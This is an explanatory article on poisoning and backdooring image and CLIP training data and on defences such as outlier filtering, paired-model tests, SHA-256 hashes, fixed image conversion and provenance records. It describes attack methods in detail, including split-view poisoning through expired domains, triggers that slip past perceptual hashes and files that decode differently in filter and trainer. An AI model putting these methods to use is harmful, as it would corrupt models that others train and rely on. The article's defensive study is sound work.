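Activation clustering splits every class in two, whether or not it contains poison, as *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) points out. The defender then needs a score and a threshold to decide which splits are suspicious. Chen and colleagues tried the silhouette score, which measures how cleanly the two groups separate. Clean classes scored between 0.07 and 0.11 and poisoned ones between 0.09 and 0.33, so the ranges overlapped slightly. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022), which studied backdoors that arise without an attacker, found much greater overlap, with many clean sets scoring higher than sets with backdoor images.

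Chen and colleagues had more success with a slower test. They trained a new model without the suspicious group and used it to classify that group. If the group consists of stop signs labelled "speed limit", the new model mostly classifies them as stop signs. The test separated the clean and poisoned groups by a wide margin. It would probably fail on clean-label poison, because the new model's predictions would match the labels.

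As with the scaling detectors, most alarms are false when poison is rare. Suppose a detector catches 90% of poisoned images and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. If 100 images in a million are poisoned, it flags 10,089 images, of which 90 are poisoned and 9,999 are clean. Only about one flagged image in 112 is poisoned, so an alarm is very weak evidence that whoever supplied the image is an attacker. Checking all the flagged images by eye would take 14 hours at five seconds each.

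However, the curator can delete everything the detector flags, including 1% of the clean images. This is worthwhile if those images are no more valuable than the rest, but outlier detectors flag unusual images, which may be the only examples of a rare disease or an uncommon road sign. The ten poisoned images that remain could also be enough for an attack, since Yang and colleagues planted a working backdoor with a single altered image.

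### Detecting poison in captioned web images

Deleting outliers worked well for Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*. They trained CLIP models on the 2.3 million captioned web pictures they could still download from the CC3M collection. CLIP has no fixed classes, so methods that examine one class at a time do not directly apply.

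They compared each picture with a random batch of 1,024. One of their scores, SLOF, is the average of *d*(*q*)/*d*(*o*) over the *k* nearest neighbours *o* of picture *q*, where *d*(*x*) is the distance from picture *x* to its *k*-th nearest neighbour in the batch. An ordinary picture scores about 1. A picture scores 3 if its *k*-th neighbour is three times as far away as its neighbours' own *k*-th neighbours are from them.

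Random batches also tend to separate poisoned pictures from one another, which makes them easier to detect. If 0.01% of the collection is poisoned, a poisoned picture has a 90% chance of being the only one in its batch of 1,024, so it usually looks isolated there even if all the poisoned pictures in the collection are similar. As the poisoned share grows, the distances between poisoned pictures and their neighbours fall sharply, but Huang and colleagues report reliable detection with up to 10% poisoned.

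The table compares SLOF with Cognitive Distillation, an older detector that looks for the smallest part of an image that gives the same model output as the whole image. Each detection figure is the chance that a random poisoned image scores higher than a random clean one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

| Trigger and share poisoned | Image encoder | Attack success rate | Cognitive Distillation | SLOF |
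|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible patch, 0.01% | ResNet-50 | 100% | 97.2% | 99.9% |
| Visible patch, clean-label, 0.07% | ResNet-50 | 95.0% | 48.7% | 97.1% |
| Visible patch, 0.1% | Vision transformer | 99.8% | 8.4% | 96.4% |
| Blended picture, 0.1% | Vision transformer | 95.8% | 96.4% | 88.4% |
| Visible patch, clean-label, 0.07% | Vision transformer | 19.0% | 50.3% | 71.5% |

SLOF was weakest on clean-label poison with the vision transformer, though that attack rarely succeeded. Huang and colleagues suggest using a ResNet-50 to clean the data and then training any other model on what remains. This should help against poison that affects both networks, but it might miss poison that affects only the final model.

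A detector that scores 99.9% still raises mostly false alarms. SLOF scored 99.86% on the 0.01% patch attack, so on average 0.14% of clean pictures rank as more suspicious than a poisoned one. In a collection of this size, that is about 3,200 clean pictures, compared with about 230 poisoned ones.

Deletion nevertheless stopped the attacks. Removing 1% of the collection, about 23,000 images, was enough to disable the patch trigger, and removing 5% was enough for the other triggers tested. When Huang and colleagues removed 10% using a related score, the success rate fell below 1% for most attacks, and accuracy on clean images hardly changed. Many of the outliers were junk, such as placeholders reading "this image is no longer available". A carefully curated collection would contain less junk, so deleting outliers would remove more useful images.

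The detection step takes about 15 minutes on four powerful graphics processors. But before detection, the curator has to train a model on the suspect data, which took about 100 processor-hours per attack, and afterwards has to train another on the cleaned data.

The search also found 798 similar pictures of number-shaped birthday candles in CC3M, all with the same caption. Nobody appears to have planted them. Huang and colleagues recovered a trigger for that caption from their own CLIP model and from a public OpenCLIP model. When they added it to ImageNet test pictures, the attack success rates were 92.4% and 98.9%. They conclude that the repeated pictures created an accidental backdoor. This is plausible, but researchers can also find backdoor-like patterns in normally trained models, so the recovered triggers alone do not prove the cause. If a curator used such a model as an image-text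 similarity filter, the filter might approve any picture that carried the trigger and the matching caption.

*Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* (Chen, Gui and colleagues, 2025) describes a later attack on models that learn from images without labels. Existing detectors struggled to identify the poison, but a defence that the researchers designed specifically for this attack removed the backdoor.

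### A guarantee that needs clean data

Esfandiari and colleagues train one model on data known to be clean and another on the suspect data, then flag an image if the two models' outputs for it differ strongly enough. This test does not assume that poisoned images look unusual.

For every possible label, each model calculates a p-value, the share of reference examples that fit their own labels no better than the picture fits that label. Each model keeps the labels whose p-value is above a threshold ε. A picture is suspicious if the two models keep no label in common. For a fighter jet with the magenta square, the clean model might keep only "fighter jet" and the poisoned model only "airliner". For a fighter jet without the square, both would keep "fighter jet".

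If the reference examples and the picture come from the same source, each model keeps the correct label with probability at least 1 − ε. If two models use independent clean datasets, both keep it with probability at least (1 − ε)². With ε at 0.05, the two models would therefore have no label in common for at most 9.75% of clean pictures.

Esfandiari and colleagues then prove that an effective attack is always detectable, but this result depends largely on their definition of "effective". At the chosen threshold, the poisoned model has to keep only the attacker's label and the clean model has to reject it, so the two models keep no label in common. An attack can succeed in practice without meeting this definition if the poisoned model prefers the attacker's label but also keeps the correct one.

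They tested the method on 500 clean and 500 poisoned images that neither model had trained on. The table gives their results for a visible patch, with ε = 0.05.

| Dataset and poison rate | Attack success rate | Poisoned pictures missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.002% | 69.0% | 48.0% | 0.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.01% | 97.6% | 6.4% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.1% | 99.8% | 2.4% | 0.8% |
| Traffic signs, 0.01% | 87.8% | 27.5% | 0.2% |
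| Traffic signs, 0.1% | 99.6% | 2.3% | 0.0% |

The test missed more than a quarter of the poisoned traffic signs in a case where the attack usually worked. The reported poison rates also understate how many different pictures were poisoned. The researchers chose new pictures to poison on each pass through the data, so a rate of 0.01% on CIFAR-10 meant five pictures per pass, but up to about 1,000 different pictures over 200 passes. An attacker who supplies fixed files cannot change which pictures are poisoned from one pass to the next.

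Against the clean-label attack of Geiping and colleagues, the test missed 9% of cases and raised false alarms in 3%. This is far better than the nearly random results of outlier filtering, but outlier filtering was used to find altered training pictures, whereas Esfandiari and colleagues tested the pictures that the attacker wanted the model to misclassify. An altered training picture of a dog still has the correct label "dog". Both models would probably classify it as a dog too, so the test would not flag it.

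The method also needs enough trusted data to train a model, which someone who scraped an entire collection from the web does not have. It would suit an operator adding new data to a trusted collection. A disagreement between the two models would then be a reason to reject the new batch, even if the operator could not identify the poisoned files in it.

### When the filter and the model receive different arrays

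The model trains on *P(b)*, but a filter with its own loading steps *F* scores *F(b)*. The two arrays can easily differ because CLIP and aesthetic models often come with their own code for decoding and resizing images.

Suppose a similarity filter shrinks images with Pillow's bicubic method, which smooths them, and the training program uses OpenCV's default method, which does not. An attacker supplies a large picture of an airliner that turns into a fighter jet when OpenCV shrinks it. The filter gives the picture and its caption, "airliner", a high score because it receives an airliner, but the model is trained on a fighter jet with that caption. A better similarity model would not help, since the score is correct for the picture the filter received. The same thing can happen if the filter blends a transparent PNG onto white and the training loader drops the alpha channel.

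If the programs are swapped, the filter receives the fighter jet and may reject the file, even though the model would have received a harmless airliner. The curator may lose one image, but no poison gets through.

The mismatch between decoders should matter much less for ordinary photographs. Small differences might move a similarity score from 0.281 to 0.279 and change the decision at a threshold of 0.28, but a picture with a score of 0.35 would pass either way. The danger comes mainly from files designed to decode differently in different programs.

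None of these detection studies measured how many poisoned images get through because of such a mismatch, and the scaling and transparency experiments did not test a quality filter and a training program together. The size of the risk in working pipelines is therefore uncertain.

A curator can remove most of the mismatch by running the filter on the decoded and resized images that the training program will use. If the filter needs a different input size, it can resize those images again, because the first resize will already have revealed any hidden picture. Random crops and colour changes during training will still alter the images, so the filter cannot check every version the model receives.

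## Hashes, provenance and fixed conversion rules

A curator who filters the same arrays that the model trains on must still make sure that nobody swaps an image after the check. Hashes can show that an image has not changed since it was checked (integrity), but not that it was harmless at the time (safety).

Wikipedia publishes a copy of its articles twice a month, and Carlini and colleagues could predict, usually to within about half an hour, when the copying software would reach a given article. A malicious edit made just before then would stay in the published copy even if an editor removed it from the live site minutes later. The copy's hash would still match for every user, because the copy would not have changed since publication.

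### Split-view poisoning

In split-view poisoning, an attacker takes over a web address listed in a dataset and replaces the picture the curator saw there. Everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards gets the new picture with the original caption.

An attacker can do this cheaply with expired domains, because anyone can register a domain once its owner stops paying for it. Carlini and colleagues checked ten datasets in 2022 and calculated how many of the images an attacker could control by spending $1,000 on expired domains. The table shows four of those datasets and one they added later.

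| Dataset | Released | Pictures on expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 | Downloads per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% | at least 15 |
| CC3M | 2018 | 1.04% | at least 0.08% | at least 29 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | at least 0.05% | at least 10 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | at least 0.10% | at least 5 |
| OBELISC | 2023 | 0.09% | at least 0.01% | not measured |

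An attacker could have bought control of about 200,000 pictures in LAION-400M for $1,000. The $60 price for 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M is yearly because the attacker has to keep renewing the domains. Older datasets tend to be more exposed, but COYO-700M was already vulnerable on the day of its release because some of the domains had expired during the nearly one year it took to collect.

The researchers bought six domains for each dataset, logged the incoming requests and answered each one with a "not found" error. In six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. The purchases gave them control of 0.01% of each dataset, according to Carlini's workshop abstract, *Practical poisoning of machine learning models*.

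They also tested whether an attacker who can't change captions could still do harm. They picked captions in LAION-400M that already suited their purpose, replaced the matching pictures in their own copy and trained a CLIP model on it. With 1,000 pictures replaced, about one in 400,000, the model gave a chosen picture the wrong label in 60% of cases. Attacks meant to make an image generator's safety filter reject a harmless picture worked more than 90% of the time. All these attacks targeted individual pictures and used no trigger, so a backdoor might not work at the same rate.

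### The search for real cases

Carlini and colleagues looked for domains whose owners and images had both changed. In CC3M, they found one by comparing the images visually. Its new owner was a domain squatter that answered every image request with an advertisement. Exact hashes flagged two more domains, but both still belonged to their original owners, who had let the registration lapse and re-encoded their images.

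For LAION-400M, the researchers had only CLIP's numerical summaries of the original pictures. Within five months of release, 175 million pictures no longer closely matched their summaries. They sampled a few thousand of the domains hosting changed pictures and found nothing malicious. They could have missed a careful attacker, because a faint trigger might barely change the summary, and a hacked website would still have its original owner.

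There still seems to be no documented case of split-view poisoning against an image dataset. PromptRiskDB's *Web-Scale Data Poisoning*, an entry in a catalogue of attacks on AI, classifies the work of Carlini and colleagues as an exercise. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) says in its supply-chain guidance that attackers are already poisoning AI training data, but its case study names no victim, dataset or attacker.

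Criminals buy expired domains on a large scale. According to TechRadar's *Even dead websites aren't safe*, the security company Infoblox counted about 65,000 re-registrations a day in the first half of 2026. One buyer controls more than 10,000 domains and has spent an estimated $7 million. These buyers want the traffic and reputation that come with an old name, and the article links them to malware scams, not to datasets. But whoever buys a domain for its traffic also gains control of any dataset entries that point to it.

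The closest documented case involves text. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the disinformation research group DFRLab, describes an audit that found state-adjacent propaganda in Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use to train language models. Hash checks would not have helped, because the propaganda was already on the pages when Common Crawl archived them.

### Cryptographic hashes and harmless changes

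The direct remedy for split-view poisoning is to publish a cryptographic hash with each web address. When the curator collects picture *x*, they record *h* = *H*(*x*), where *H* is a hash function such as SHA-256. A user who later downloads *x′* from that address calculates *H*(*x′*) and discards the picture if the result differs from *h*. Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same SHA-256 hash, so a replaced picture fails the check.

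The curator has to calculate the hash when collecting the image. If the curator of a dataset like COYO-700M waited until release, they might record the hash of an image that someone had already replaced.

Hash checks also reject harmless changes. Carlini and colleagues had the original files of CC3M, which contained 3.3 million pictures in 2018. In 2023, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Websites change a file's bytes whenever they re-encode, crop or resize a picture or upload a sharper version. A strict check would discard the other 1.8 million, or 62% of the pictures still online. If an attacker had replaced 0.01% of the available pictures, about 290 of the rejected ones would be poisoned, or roughly one in 6,200.

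A user who cannot lose so much data could treat the changed pictures as new and review and filter them again. This saves most of them, but poison that gets past these checks would enter the dataset.

After hearing from Carlini and colleagues, the maintainers of CC3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B began publishing SHA-256 hashes of the images. OBELISC and two other datasets released after the study first appeared had no hashes.

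Published hashes don't help if nobody checks them. PubFig and FaceScrub, two collections of celebrity faces, already had hashes, but only one of the six most popular download scripts for each could verify them. Users also have to know what a hash covers. One release of LAION-5B included hashes of the image URLs and captions, which would still match if someone replaced the image.

### Why perceptual hashes give weak protection

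Many of the harmless changes would pass a perceptual hash check. A simple perceptual hash shrinks the picture to an 8 by 8 grid of grey cells and records whether each cell is lighter or darker than the average, which gives 64 bits. Two pictures match if their hashes differ in only a few bits. In a 1,024 by 1,024 pixel picture, each cell averages 16,384 pixels. Re-encoding makes some pixels slightly lighter and others slightly darker, so the averages hardly change.

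But averaging also hides a trigger. Suppose an attacker pastes a 32-by-32-pixel magenta square inside one light grey cell with a value of 200. Magenta converts to a grey of about 105, and the square covers a sixteenth of the cell, so the cell's average falls by only about 6 levels, which will usually change at most one bit of the hash. A faint pattern spread over the picture would change the averages even less.

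Someone who takes over an address could therefore serve the original picture with a trigger added, and the altered picture would probably pass the hash check even if the attacker didn't try to fool it. The caption would still be correct, so this would be clean-label poisoning.

An attacker can also target the hash itself. A vast number of pictures share any given 64-bit hash, and Carlini and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers altered pictures to fool perceptual hashes. They conclude that switching to such hashes would not meaningfully prevent their attack. The perceptual hashes that come with COYO-700M can still help a user spot an accidental replacement, such as an advertisement that has replaced a picture of a dog.

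### Converting each image once

Even when the file's hash matches, the reviewer, the filter and the model can receive different pictures. The curator can prevent this by converting each file once and using the result for everything that follows:

1. Decode the file with a fixed version of one library.
2. Apply the colour profile or gamma field and the orientation tag, then remove them.
3. Blend any transparency onto a stated background, such as white.
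4. Shrink the picture with area averaging.
5. If re-encoding is part of the cleaning, do it now and decode the result.
6. Store the array without further loss and record its hash.
7. Review and filter that array, then check its hash again before training on it.

It matters whether software shrinks a transparent picture before or after blending it onto a background. *Resizing Graphic Designs With Transparency*, a thread on OpenCV's user forum, explains that shrinking a transparent picture mixes the hidden colours of transparent pixels into the visible edges. Suppose a fully transparent pixel with a stored value of 0 lies next to an opaque pixel with a value of 200. Blending them onto white first gives 255 and 200, which average to 227.5. If the software shrinks first, it averages the stored values to 100 and the opacities to 0.5. Blending then gives 177.5, which is darker because the average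 included the hidden black.

Reviewers need to see the stored array without further conversion. If it is too small to examine comfortably, the viewing software can enlarge each pixel into a block of the same colour, since smooth enlargement could soften a faint pattern.

Lossless PNGs take more than three times as much space as JPEGs. A curator without enough storage for PNGs could store JPEGs, show reviewers the decoded result and record the hash of the decoded array. If the training program used a different decoder, checking its output against the hash would reveal any difference.

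The table shows what this procedure does about each of the gaps described so far.

| Gap | Effect of converting once | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Image-scaling attacks | Area averaging keeps the hidden picture out, and reviewers see the small version | Content designed to emerge under averaging, if reviewers miss it |
| Transparency | Everyone receives the same blended picture | Harmless pictures that look wrong on the chosen background |
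| Gamma and colour profiles | The reviewer and the model receive the same colours | Wrong or missing settings |
| Orientation tags | The software turns each picture before review | Wrong or missing tags |
| Decoder differences | Only one decoder produces training arrays | A different decoder in the deployed system |
| Filter mismatch | The filter scores the stored array | Poison that looks ordinary to the filter |
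| Replaced files | The hash no longer matches | Files poisoned before the curator recorded a hash |
| Faint triggers | Shrinking and re-encoding may weaken them | Triggers that survive and that people overlook |

The most serious remaining problem is poison already in the stored array. If an attacker supplies a small picture at its final size, decoding and blending don't remove a faint pattern in it, and mild compression may not either. The hash then protects the poisoned array from later changes just as it would a clean one.

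Staying on one software version also has drawbacks. Old decoders may have known security holes, so the curator should run them on an isolated machine. Any upgrade may change the arrays. The curator can tell from the hashes which arrays changed but not by how much, because a rounding difference of one level changes a hash as completely as a different picture would. The curator would have to compare the old and new arrays pixel by pixel and send only the substantial changes back for review.

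Using a single decoder also loses the robustness that *SysNoise* found when the decoder varied during training. A curator could regain it by storing several versions of each picture, each with its own hash and review, but using the same conversion software in the deployed system is simpler.

A fixed procedure is also easier for an attacker to plan around. Varying the compression quality from picture to picture before review would make this harder while keeping the shared array.

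### What img2dataset does today

The popular downloader img2dataset follows some of these rules by default. Version 1.47.0 shrinks pictures by area averaging, which protects against scaling attacks at that step. It also calculates the SHA-256 hash of each raw download, but compares it with a published hash only if the user turns on verification. According to the tool's PyPI page, some good pictures fail this check because websites have slightly changed them.

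Its example for LAION-5B uses MD5, an older hash function. People can construct two different files with the same MD5 hash, so an attacker who supplied the original picture could prepare a harmful one with the same hash and swap it in later. This doesn't help an attacker who only buys a domain and has to match the hash of a picture someone else made.

The tool's PyPI page lists no option for choosing a background colour or applying an orientation tag. The tool saves EXIF data separately by default, but users would have to test how it treats transparent and rotated pictures. Its default output is JPEG, so later programs at least receive pictures with the transparency already removed. A curator who reviews and filters these saved copies avoids several of the mismatches, but needs to add a hash of each copy or its decoded array.

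### Hashing labels and derived files together

Someone with access to the pipeline can alter a training array after the original file has passed its hash check. In *Poisoned Acoustics*, Dahme (2025) studied this problem with a system that identifies vehicles by sound. The system converts each recording into a spectrogram, a picture of its frequencies over time, and trains on the spectrogram. The recording corresponds to an image file, and the spectrogram to a training array.

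Dahme relabelled 48 truck recordings (0.5% of the dataset) as cars. The model then classified 95.7% of trucks as cars, but its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6% because trucks are rare. In another attack, Dahme also added a white square to the relabelled spectrograms. The table gives Dahme's assessment of which controls would detect each attack.

| Control | Relabelling only | Relabelling and white square |
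|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | No | No |
| Accuracy for each class | Yes | No |
| Hashes of label files | Yes | Partly |
| Hashes of spectrogram files | Yes | Yes |
| Signed files at every stage | Yes | Yes |
| Looking at the spectrograms | Partly | Yes |

Dahme did not test these controls, and two of the entries look wrong. Relabelling leaves the spectrograms unchanged, so hashing them alone could not reveal it. The model from the second attack also mistook 94.9% of trucks without the square for cars, so checking the accuracy for each class should have exposed the attack. Hashing derived files still makes sense, because if an attacker added the square without changing any labels, hashes of the labels and recordings would still match.

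To create Dahme's proposed record, software hashes each example's name and label together with the hashes of its recording and spectrogram. It then combines the results in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating this until a single hash represents the whole dataset. This structure is a Merkle tree. Changing one label or one pixel changes the final hash, so the training program can recalculate it and stop if it differs from the signed value. In a dataset of a million examples, someone can prove that a particular example belongs by supplying about 20 hashes. A record for images could also include the version and settings of the conversion software.

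### Government guidance on provenance

Provenance records show where data came from and who changed it. Security agencies in the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom jointly recommended them in NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025). The agencies call split-view poisoning a viable threat. They want curators to publish hashes of raw data, and users to discard downloads that don't match those hashes. They also advise curators to download their own lists again periodically and remove or review anything that has changed.

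They recommend an append-only record, where people can add entries but can't change old ones unnoticed. Whoever revises the data should add a digital signature, which requires a secret key. If software resizes or crops a picture and keeps the result, the new version should get its own entry describing the change. Before each training run, the operator should verify the database's certificate. If the check fails, the operator should abort the run and audit the data.

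Ordinary web crawls have no trusted original to compare against, so the agencies repeat a suggestion by Carlini and colleagues to trust a picture and caption only if they appear together on many websites. This would stop someone who controls a single domain, but it would also remove rare pictures. It wouldn't prove that the remaining pictures are safe either, since the repeated birthday-candle pictures in CC3M might well have passed the test.

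The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) revised its supply-chain guidance in March 2026 with agencies from seven other countries. It warns that hashes and signatures detect only changes made after publication, so it recommends keeping outside data on isolated systems until automated tests have scanned it for poison and other problems. The Centre expects better tools for tracking every change since a dataset's creation, but says they are still in development.

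Provenance records can also help after someone finds a poisoned image. For example, if a random check finds three, and the records show that all three came from the same contributor or from domains that changed hands in the same month, the curator can search the rest of that material first. An attacker could make this harder by using unrelated accounts and domains, but that would cost more.
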